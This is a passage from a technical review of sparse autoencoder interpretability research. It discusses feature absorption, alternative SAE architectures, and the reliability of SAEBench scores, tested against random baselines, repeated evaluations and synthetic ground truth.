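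C2R reconstructs less accurately if its penalty is too strong. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 reduced absorption from 0.193 to 0.059 in single runs on Gemma, with no change in the KL score. At a weight of 10, absorption fell to 0.043, but the KL score dropped from 0.963 to 0.952. Removing the cosine term lowered the KL score to 0.844. The SAE without that term also had the highest automated interpretability score in the comparison, 0.987, so someone choosing by interpretability alone would have picked the SAE with the worst reconstruction.

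Penalising similar directions is risky if the model's own directions overlap. The latent for "st" in the previous section had a cosine similarity of 0.476 with the probe for S, and nobody knows how much of that overlap came from the SAE and how much from the model. If it came from the model, a similarity penalty could improve the absorption score by making the SAE learn the wrong direction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress legitimate features whose directions are moderately similar.

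Choosing which directions to compare also matters. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises similarity between one latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction. In the family of solutions from the absorption proof, that similarity is zero at every degree of absorption:

$$e_1^{\top} w_2 = (d_1 - \delta d_2)^{\top}(d_2 + \delta d_1) = \delta - \delta = 0$$

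The parent latent's encoder has exactly the negative component needed to cancel the parent direction in the child's decoder, so this penalty alone would not prevent that kind of absorption. The design also requires its top-level latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, which should discourage absorption in the same way as a Matryoshka prefix.

### Building a hierarchy into the encoder

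Tree SAE combines nested losses with a rule that a child latent can fire only when its assigned parent does. Cao and colleagues trained it on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small with about 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. Its absorption was close to Matryoshka's and well below TopK's, and it reconstructed the activations better than both. At about 6,000 latents it had less absorption than Matryoshka, while at about 49,000 the two were similar.

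Tree SAE leaves some latents unused, because a child latent assigned to an inactive parent can never fire. Cao and colleagues periodically move inactive children to parents with a larger share of the training loss. In one test with four levels, this reduced the share of inactive latents on the third level from 8% to almost zero. They still report more inactive latents than in other designs.

The firing rule cannot prevent every case of absorption. Many latents that absorb a first letter also fire on words that start with other letters, and they would lose those words if they were children of that letter's latent. They could be placed elsewhere in the tree and still absorb the letter. The nested losses may therefore explain much of the improvement, which would be consistent with the close match with Matryoshka.

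Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, use a different kind of rule. Their KronSAE computes a smaller set of preliminary latents and combines them in pairs. If the two preliminary values are $u$ and $v$, the final latent's value, before a TopK step, is:

$$z = \sqrt{uv} \quad \text{if } u > 0 \text{ and } v > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

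KronSAE groups its preliminary latents, so a group with two sets of four uses eight encoder rows to produce 16 final latents. On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents and L0 values from 8 to 64, KronSAE generally had less absorption than TopK. Explained variance was similar, and some versions cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of it.

Kurochkin and colleagues suggest that the pairing rule limits absorption and that the groups keep correlated features together. Shared encoder rows may also make exceptions harder to create, because to stop one final latent from firing on "short", training has to change a preliminary latent that several other final latents use. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The preliminary latents often responded to several unrelated things, so the design moves some of the mixing to an earlier step.

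Matching pursuit shows the risk of judging such designs by toy data. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposed it to extract hierarchical features, and Cao and colleagues report that it learned a synthetic hierarchy that Matryoshka could not fully reconstruct. But on GPT-2 Small, it had the best reconstruction of the four designs they tested and significantly more absorption than TopK. The synthetic experiments with thousands of features showed the same pattern, with matching pursuit explaining the most variance but producing poor codes.

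### Labels other than first letters

Every absorption rate in these comparisons comes from the first-letter task. The studies use different models and designs, but they all measure the same 26 parent concepts, and several share evaluation code. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about whether Matryoshka or C2R would preserve a latent for "fruit" or "deception".

Absorption scores can depend heavily on the setting. BatchTopK scored 0.191 on Gemma-2-2B but only 0.007 on Qwen3-8B, where all four designs scored below 0.01. Chanin and colleagues had found absorption in early layers of a smaller Qwen model, so it does occur in the Qwen family. Layer 20 of Qwen3-8B may represent first letters differently, or the test may work poorly there. Either way, near-zero scores for every design don't help in choosing between them.

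Bussmann and colleagues give one example that does not involve spelling. They trained SAEs of increasing width on a small model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" but kept a general latent that also fired on the name. This looks like the same failure as with "short", but it is a single example that the researchers selected.

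SCR provides broader evidence, though it is less direct. If information about gender has moved into many latents for specific names, setting a few general latents to zero will not remove it. Matryoshka had the best SCR scores on Gemma-2-2B, as absorption would predict. Jin and colleagues also report the share of the possible improvement that each design achieved in their own test:

| | SCR |
|---|---|
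| BatchTopK | 0.035 |
| OrtSAE | 0.086 |
| C2R | 0.105 |
| Matryoshka | 0.117 |

The order is the same as for absorption on Gemma, but this does not establish absorption as the cause, because SCR would also fall if an SAE split gender into several latents or mixed it with occupation. The best design achieved only about 12% of the possible improvement.

On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for a fair test. That is plausible, but the result could also mean the advantage does not extend to all models.

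Board games offer many more labels with known answers. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues evaluated SAEs on models trained only on transcripts of chess or Othello games. The rules determine the board exactly after every move, so the researchers could check the latents against it. Their coverage score measured whether single latents matched facts about the board, such as a knight on a given square. A second score, board reconstruction, measured how much of the board they could recover from the latents.

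When Bussmann and colleagues ran these tests on a chess model, Matryoshka did about as well as the other designs at an L0 below 150 and slightly worse above it. They give this result little weight because they care mainly about large language models, and because an L0 of 150 is high for a model whose activations have only 512 dimensions. Still, the chess test is the broadest one here with exact labels, and it did not reproduce Matryoshka's advantage on first letters. This may be because the labels mostly describe individual squares, so few form the parent and child pairs that produce absorption.

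As with first letters, labelling a concept exactly does not show that the model uses it. A chess model might represent "this bishop attacks the king" as a single feature and have no separate feature for each square.

### SAE probes and ordinary probes

A more practical test is whether an SAE helps with a task that people can already do without one. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained directly on activations, using 113 binary classification datasets. They included cases where the training data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results, even though a short list of meaningful latents might have helped in these conditions.

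Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. Ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than sparse probes on SAE latents, especially on types of prompts absent from the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

Absorption could contribute to these failures, because a small set of latents detects a concept poorly when those latents unexpectedly fail to fire on some of its examples. However, an ordinary probe can combine every direction in the activation, so it might outperform even an SAE that had recovered all the model's features. An SAE should have no single latent for harmful intent if the model has no single feature for it. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that simpler methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks, but kept those tasks so that the benchmark would cover diverse criteria.

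## Tests of the metrics themselves: random baselines, noise and known answers

The comparisons in the previous section depend on the scores being reliable. Researchers have tested the scores by applying them to SAEs that should fail because parts of them are random, to the same SAE several times, and to SAEs trained on synthetic data, where they can compute each SAE's true quality. Most of the SAEBench scores they examined did poorly on at least one of these tests. Researchers have examined the absorption score far less.

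### Frozen baselines

Besides their synthetic experiments, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language-model activations while holding one part of each SAE at or near random values. They used three versions:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps its random decoder directions throughout training, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps random encoder weights, so each latent responds to a random direction, and the decoder learns to make the best of it.
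- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each decoder direction move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

If a score measures how well an SAE has learned a model's features, these baselines should score much worse than a fully trained SAE. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160, the gaps were small. The best baseline explained 0.79 of the variance, against 0.85 for the fully trained SAE. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent. On causal editing (the RAVEL score), it was slightly ahead, at 0.73 against 0.72.

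However, these figures use whichever baseline did best on each score, and no single baseline did well on all of them. For the BatchTopK design, the averages over three runs were:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
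| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The good results for reconstruction and causal editing come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and the good result for probing comes from the Frozen Decoder. Even the Frozen Decoder reflects some information about the real activations. Its directions are drawn from a random distribution with the same covariance as those activations, so they favour directions in which the activations vary. With uniformly random directions, its explained variance was only 0.430.

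Korznikov and colleagues also tested another layer of Gemma and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30 and on causal editing in 20 of 30. Some of the remaining differences could be real but too small to detect with three runs per SAE. The paper's claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is therefore too strong, although SAEs with random parts still come uncomfortably close.

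RAVEL's causal editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One Frozen Decoder on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at the chance level of 0.5, but it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. On the later Gemma layer, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52. The scores on those two layers seem to be similar because the test hardly works there, rather than because random directions are good for editing. Layer 12 of Gemma is more informative, since the trained SAE and the Soft-Frozen Decoder both scored well above 0.5.

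### Whether a lightly constrained decoder still learns

Korznikov and colleagues anticipate the objection that the Soft-Frozen Decoder isn't really random. For Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations and SAEs with 73,728 latents, they calculate that the probability of any latent starting within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature is less than $10^{-315}$. The constraint therefore makes it practically impossible for a latent to point exactly at that feature.

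The calculation rules out exact matches, but a latent can learn a lot without one. A cosine of 0.8 allows a rotation of 37 degrees. Suppose the starting direction $w_0$ is perpendicular to the feature's direction $d$, as random directions in so many dimensions nearly are. The latent can then move to:

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,d$$

Its cosine with the feature is now 0.6, while the average for a random direction is about 0.02. This latent would contain much of the feature as well as its random component.

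Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits, which give a way to weigh the reply. The table adds the largest cosine that a latent could reach with a perpendicular feature, and ends with a decoder frozen at uniformly random directions:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest cosine with a feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
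| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Letting the random directions rotate by up to 18 degrees, the most that a minimum cosine similarity of 0.95 allows, raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the causal editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. Small movements away from the random directions therefore seem to account for much of the baseline's success on these two scores.

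It does not work for sparse probing, which hardly depends on how far the decoder can move because it uses only the encoder's output, and in both decoder baselines the encoder is free to learn. The Frozen Encoder is the stricter test. It reached 0.638, so random encoder directions gave about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a label by chance. On automated interpretability, the Frozen Encoder did much worse than the headline figure, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

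Korznikov and colleagues have another reason to suspect that SAEs learn little. After 5% of its training, one of their ordinary SAEs already explained 0.80 of the variance, against 0.86 at the end, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved. But an SAE may keep learning after reconstruction levels off, so its early decoder directions can be a poor guide to its final ones. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports an experiment on a small model of modular arithmetic in which reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20. Agreement between the decoders of different training runs was then no better than chance, but it kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and reached 2.4 times the chance level.

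Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing the design with them on each score separately. This is sensible and practical for most academic work, since the baselines take about as much compute to train as the SAE.

### Shuffled decoders and untrained models

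Chanin's audit of SAEBench, published in May 2026, includes a harsher version of the same test. He made two damaged copies of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. He shuffled the decoder directions among the latents in one copy, and in the other he randomized the weights and set a threshold that kept L0 at about 125, as in the original.

Two scores from the previous section, SCR and TPP, depend on the number of latents, $N$, that the test sets to zero. SCR is the share of the accuracy gap between a biased and an unbiased classifier that closes without the $N$ latents most associated with the unwanted cue. TPP is the accuracy that one class's probe loses without its $N$ most important latents, minus the average loss of the other classes' probes. The standard setting for both is $N = 10$. The two damaged SAEs scored as follows:

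| | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger task set | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three scores do not change when the decoder is useless, because they do not depend on it. A researcher who reported only probing and interpretability could therefore miss a fault that any measure of reconstruction would reveal. All six scores fall for the fully random SAE, but its probing accuracy of 0.74 could easily be mistaken for that of a weak but working SAE. Interpreting a probing score therefore requires knowing the random baseline, which depends on the tasks.

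In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of the language model rather than the SAE. SAEs fitted to the activations of these random models had interpretability and reconstruction scores broadly similar to those of SAEs fitted to trained models. A high score therefore doesn't show that the SAE has found something the model learned.

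The latents' explanations can still be accurate. Even an untrained model gives different words different activations, so a latent could respond to one word and be correctly explained as doing so. That explanation would describe the model's input, not its computation. Absorption scores on first letters might have a similar problem, since a word's spelling is also a property of the input.

### Scoring the same SAE repeatedly

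Many SAEBench scores involve random choices, such as which latents to explain or which examples to train a probe on. To measure this noise, Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE (about 65,000 latents) five times, changing only the random seed.

If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. With only five scores, $s$ is itself uncertain, so Chanin uses the $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom. For a 95% test, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs is then:

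$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The results varied widely (the figure for TPP with $N = 10$ comes from applying the formula to his data):

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger probing test, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
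| Original probing test, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The larger probing test, sae-probes, was added to SAEBench after the original publication. It builds on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and tunes each classifier by cross-validation. Its smallest reliable difference is about a ninth of the original probing test's. For TPP at its standard setting, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

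In the SCR results of Jin and colleagues, Matryoshka scored 0.012 higher than C2R and 0.082 higher than BatchTopK. If these scores were about as noisy as Chanin's at $N = 10$, single evaluations could distinguish BatchTopK from the other two but could not show whether Matryoshka or C2R was better.

The limits are approximate, since the standard deviation differed by up to a factor of about two between the four SAEs he checked. Repeating the evaluation helps. With three scores for each SAE, the formula's multiplier falls from 3.93 to about 2.3. (Chanin gives 1.6, which is the value for a normal distribution with a known standard deviation.)

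### Telling similar SAEs apart

Retraining the same design also changes its scores, which adds to the uncertainty from evaluation noise. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. The variants differed only in how many nested prefixes each training step used, from one to four. For each of 34 scores, he calculated how much of the variation came from the variant, the training run and the checkpoint.

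Differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven scores, a level that pure noise would reach less than one time in a thousand. Four of the seven were basic measurements such as mean squared error and explained variance. The others were causal editing and two versions of the larger probing test. In the original probing test with one latent, differences between variants accounted for 5% of the variation and the training run accounted for 71%.

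For nine of the 34 scores, a different variant came out best in each of the three runs. Choosing among the four variants at random would produce this result 37.5% of the time, or for about 13 scores, so the count is weak evidence that the scores are unreliable. The shares of variation are better evidence, and Chanin treats the count as an illustration rather than as separate evidence.

The scores did better with SAEs that differed more. Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at L0 values of 50 and 100 on 1.5 billion tokens each and saved them at intervals. He then divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next:

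| | Spread divided by fluctuation |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 14.2 |
| Larger probing test | 5.4–6.6 |
| Original probing test, one latent | 4.2 |
| SCR, $N$ from 2 to 20 | 3.5–3.9 |
| Causal editing | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |

Reconstruction scores separated the SAEs more consistently than any other kind of score. On this set, the rankings from different scores had an average correlation of 0.44. For the four Matryoshka variants, the average was only 0.08, so the choice of score practically determined which one ranked first.

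Mean squared error gives consistent rankings, but it can favour the wrong SAE. It ranked the four Matryoshka variants in the same order in every training run, with the one-prefix variant best and the four-prefix variant worst. That is the order to expect if each additional nested loss makes reconstruction somewhat worse, but it doesn't show which variant had the best latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that low noise does not validate a score as a measure of recovery. It also objects that Chanin recommends some scores that he could not test against a ground truth, such as automated interpretability and causal editing, because they need real text or a real language model.

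### Scores that fall during training

Chanin expects a good metric's score to rise as an SAE trains. Scores for reconstruction, probing, interpretability and causal editing rose in the four long training runs. TPP rose at $N = 10$ but fell for all four SAEs at $N = 50$ and above. SCR at its standard setting fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The larger rate amounts to a drop of about 0.09 over the part of the run he measured, three times the smallest reliable difference.

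He concludes that these scores give the absurd result that training makes an SAE worse. But a falling SCR could reflect a real fault in the SAE, because Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increases with training time, and more absorption should lower SCR. Consistent with this, the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50, which should have less absorption, showed a slight rise in SCR at $N = 10$, while the BatchTopK SAEs showed a fall. Nobody has tested this explanation by measuring absorption and SCR on the same checkpoints.

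Another possible explanation for the decline of TPP at large $N$ is that the test removes too many latents. If training concentrates a profession into a few latents, then most of the 500 that the test removes have little to do with that profession, and removing them damages the other professions' probes too, which would lower the score.

Scores may also rise very little with more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares L1-penalised SAEs with about 64,000 latents, trained on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B. In one set, probing accuracy with one latent was 0.756 after 5 million tokens, 0.797 after 50 million and 0.805 after 500 million. The last gain is well below the smallest reliable difference in Chanin's test. The causal editing score was slightly lower after 500 million tokens (0.641) than after 5 million (0.657). These SAEs had an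 L0 of around 1,300, so they may not be typical, but the result suggests that the scores don't measure much of what happens late in training.

### Comparing scores with known answers

A score can be repeatable and rise with training but still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore built imitations of the probing, SCR and TPP tests for SynthSAEBench, whose true features he knew. A probing task might ask whether feature 1,347 is present, or whether at least one of two features is. He ran the tests on the 35 synthetic-data SAEs described earlier and compared the resulting rankings with those from dictionary MCC and F1. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

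| | Correlation with dictionary MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing one feature, one latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing one feature, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing combined features, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, $N = 500$ | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, although its scores can saturate. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, while dictionary MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A classifier with 16 latents can apparently compensate for mediocre latents. Harder questions about combined features separated the SAEs much better, as did allowing only one latent. The single-latent result supports Karvonen and colleagues' focus on one latent, but their original single-latent test was the least repeatable version in the noise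 results. The larger task set seems to be the best compromise.

Chanin leniently counts a score as successful if it tracks either dictionary MCC or F1, which peak at different L0 values. No score in the test had a correlation above 0.52 with F1 for features that the SAEs could be expected to track, so none is a good guide to whether latents fire at the right times. Someone using a latent as a detector would need that accuracy, and absorption reduces it.

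A latent can have a near-perfect dictionary score and still fail to fire when its feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examined two TopK SAEs with 128 latents, trained on a toy model with known features. In the better SAE, two latents had cosines above 0.999 with true features but never fired on 500 inputs containing those features. Tests against known features therefore need to check the latents' activations as well as their dictionary directions.

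SCR performs worse than its correlation of 0.65 suggests. At its standard setting, which removes ten latents, Chanin's perfect oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the oracle has a single latent for each feature. If the unwanted cue is one feature, removing its latent is enough, and the other nine removals can only do harm. A worse SAE that spreads the cue over ten latents would lose less. The negative correlations at larger $N$ fit this explanation.

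The correlation for SCR also depended on incidental choices. In one run it was 0.79 when the classifier trained on batches of 16 examples and 0.54 with batches of 64. Across four versions of the synthetic data, it ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, but chance could explain part of that range because three versions had only five trained SAEs each.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong, since at its standard setting its scores were mostly noise on the real SAE and unrelated to dictionary MCC on the synthetic ones. The case against SCR at small $N$ is less clear-cut. It correlated positively with both ground-truth measures on the main synthetic data, and it detected the shuffled decoder that probing missed. But small differences in SCR aren't enough to rank one design above another, and the SCR results in the previous section are weaker evidence about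 absorption than they first appeared.

### What is known about the absorption score

Chanin left the absorption score out of the audit because it measures one specific fault rather than overall quality. That is a fair reason not to expect it to track dictionary MCC, but researchers now use the score to rank designs, so its repeatability and correctness still need testing. No published study seems to have run all three kinds of test on either the original ablation metric or SAEBench's projection score.

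*Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a 2026 personal post by Jakub Dvořák, compares the two approaches outside spelling in a small test on the label "is capitalised", using Gemma Scope SAEs. The projection version flagged absorption on 12% of 130 tokens, against 3% when he used a random direction instead of the probe's. The ablation version flagged none of 727 candidate tokens on Gemma-2-2B or 273 on Gemma-2-9B.

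Dvořák ruled out two simple explanations for the zero result. Gemma-2-9B answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, so the model could do the task. At the same layer, the ablation version gave an absorption rate of 4.5% for first letters. He also made the spelling task harder until the model's accuracy was about 90%, and absorption was still between 1.7% and 3.5%.

He concludes that the projection version probably over-reports absorption for capitalisation, which an SAE may spread over several latents. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited to one author, one family of models and one label with enough data, and the 95% confidence intervals for the 12% and the 3% overlap slightly. His projection version counts a token only if a single latent dominates, whereas SAEBench's current score sums the contributions of many latents. The 12% is therefore not an SAEBench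 score, although the post calls the method the SAEBench standard.

A near-zero effect from ablating one direction doesn't show that a model has no use for the information in it. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the direction that a probe used and then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case he tested, because the same information was also present in other directions. In the capitalisation test, a specific latent could carry the missing direction and still have little effect when ablated if the model can read capitalisation elsewhere. The two versions would then disagree, because one tests whether the SAE has moved the direction and the other tests whether the model depends on the latent that now carries it.

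Research on other SAE scores also found that probes and ablations often disagree. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the effect that a probe implies for each latent with the effect of setting that latent to zero. On GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the probe implied little or no effect in 29–37% of the cases compared, usually because the probe read only the final token and the latent did not fire there. Where the two effects had the same sign, the probe overstated the ablation effect by a median factor of 7.5 to 11. The study did not test absorption, but it makes the disagreement Dvořák found less surprising.

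His post also reports that the ablation version depends on how well the model does the task. For first letters, the ablation rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection rate stayed at about 60%. If this holds generally, ablation rates can't be compared between models that spell well and models that spell badly, even if their SAEs have the same fault.

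A random or otherwise useless SAE would be a good test of both metrics. The very sparse ReLU SAEs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* are close to useless, since their main latents missed up to 91% of a letter's tokens without absorption. A low absorption rate can therefore mean that an SAE has no latent for the concept. SAEBench's score could err in the opposite direction, as in the earlier example of a token whose first letter the SAE had lost. Scoring the frozen baselines would show how serious both problems are.

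Random labels offer another control. Zhang and colleagues, who define absorption differently, tested their measure by replacing the true members of word families with members of other families. Two of their statistics gave much stronger results for real families than for mixed ones. A third did not (p = 0.108), so the control could rule out a measure that looked reasonable. For first letters, researchers could group words at random, train a probe for each group and check how much absorption the metrics still detect.

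The projection score can also be tested against a known answer. SynthSAEBench includes parent and child features, so a researcher can count how often a parent's latent fails to activate when a child is present. Applying the projection score to the same SAEs, with probes trained on the parent labels, would show whether it ranks them in the same order as the count does. The ablation metric cannot be tested this way because it needs a language model that uses the features, which synthetic activations do not provide.
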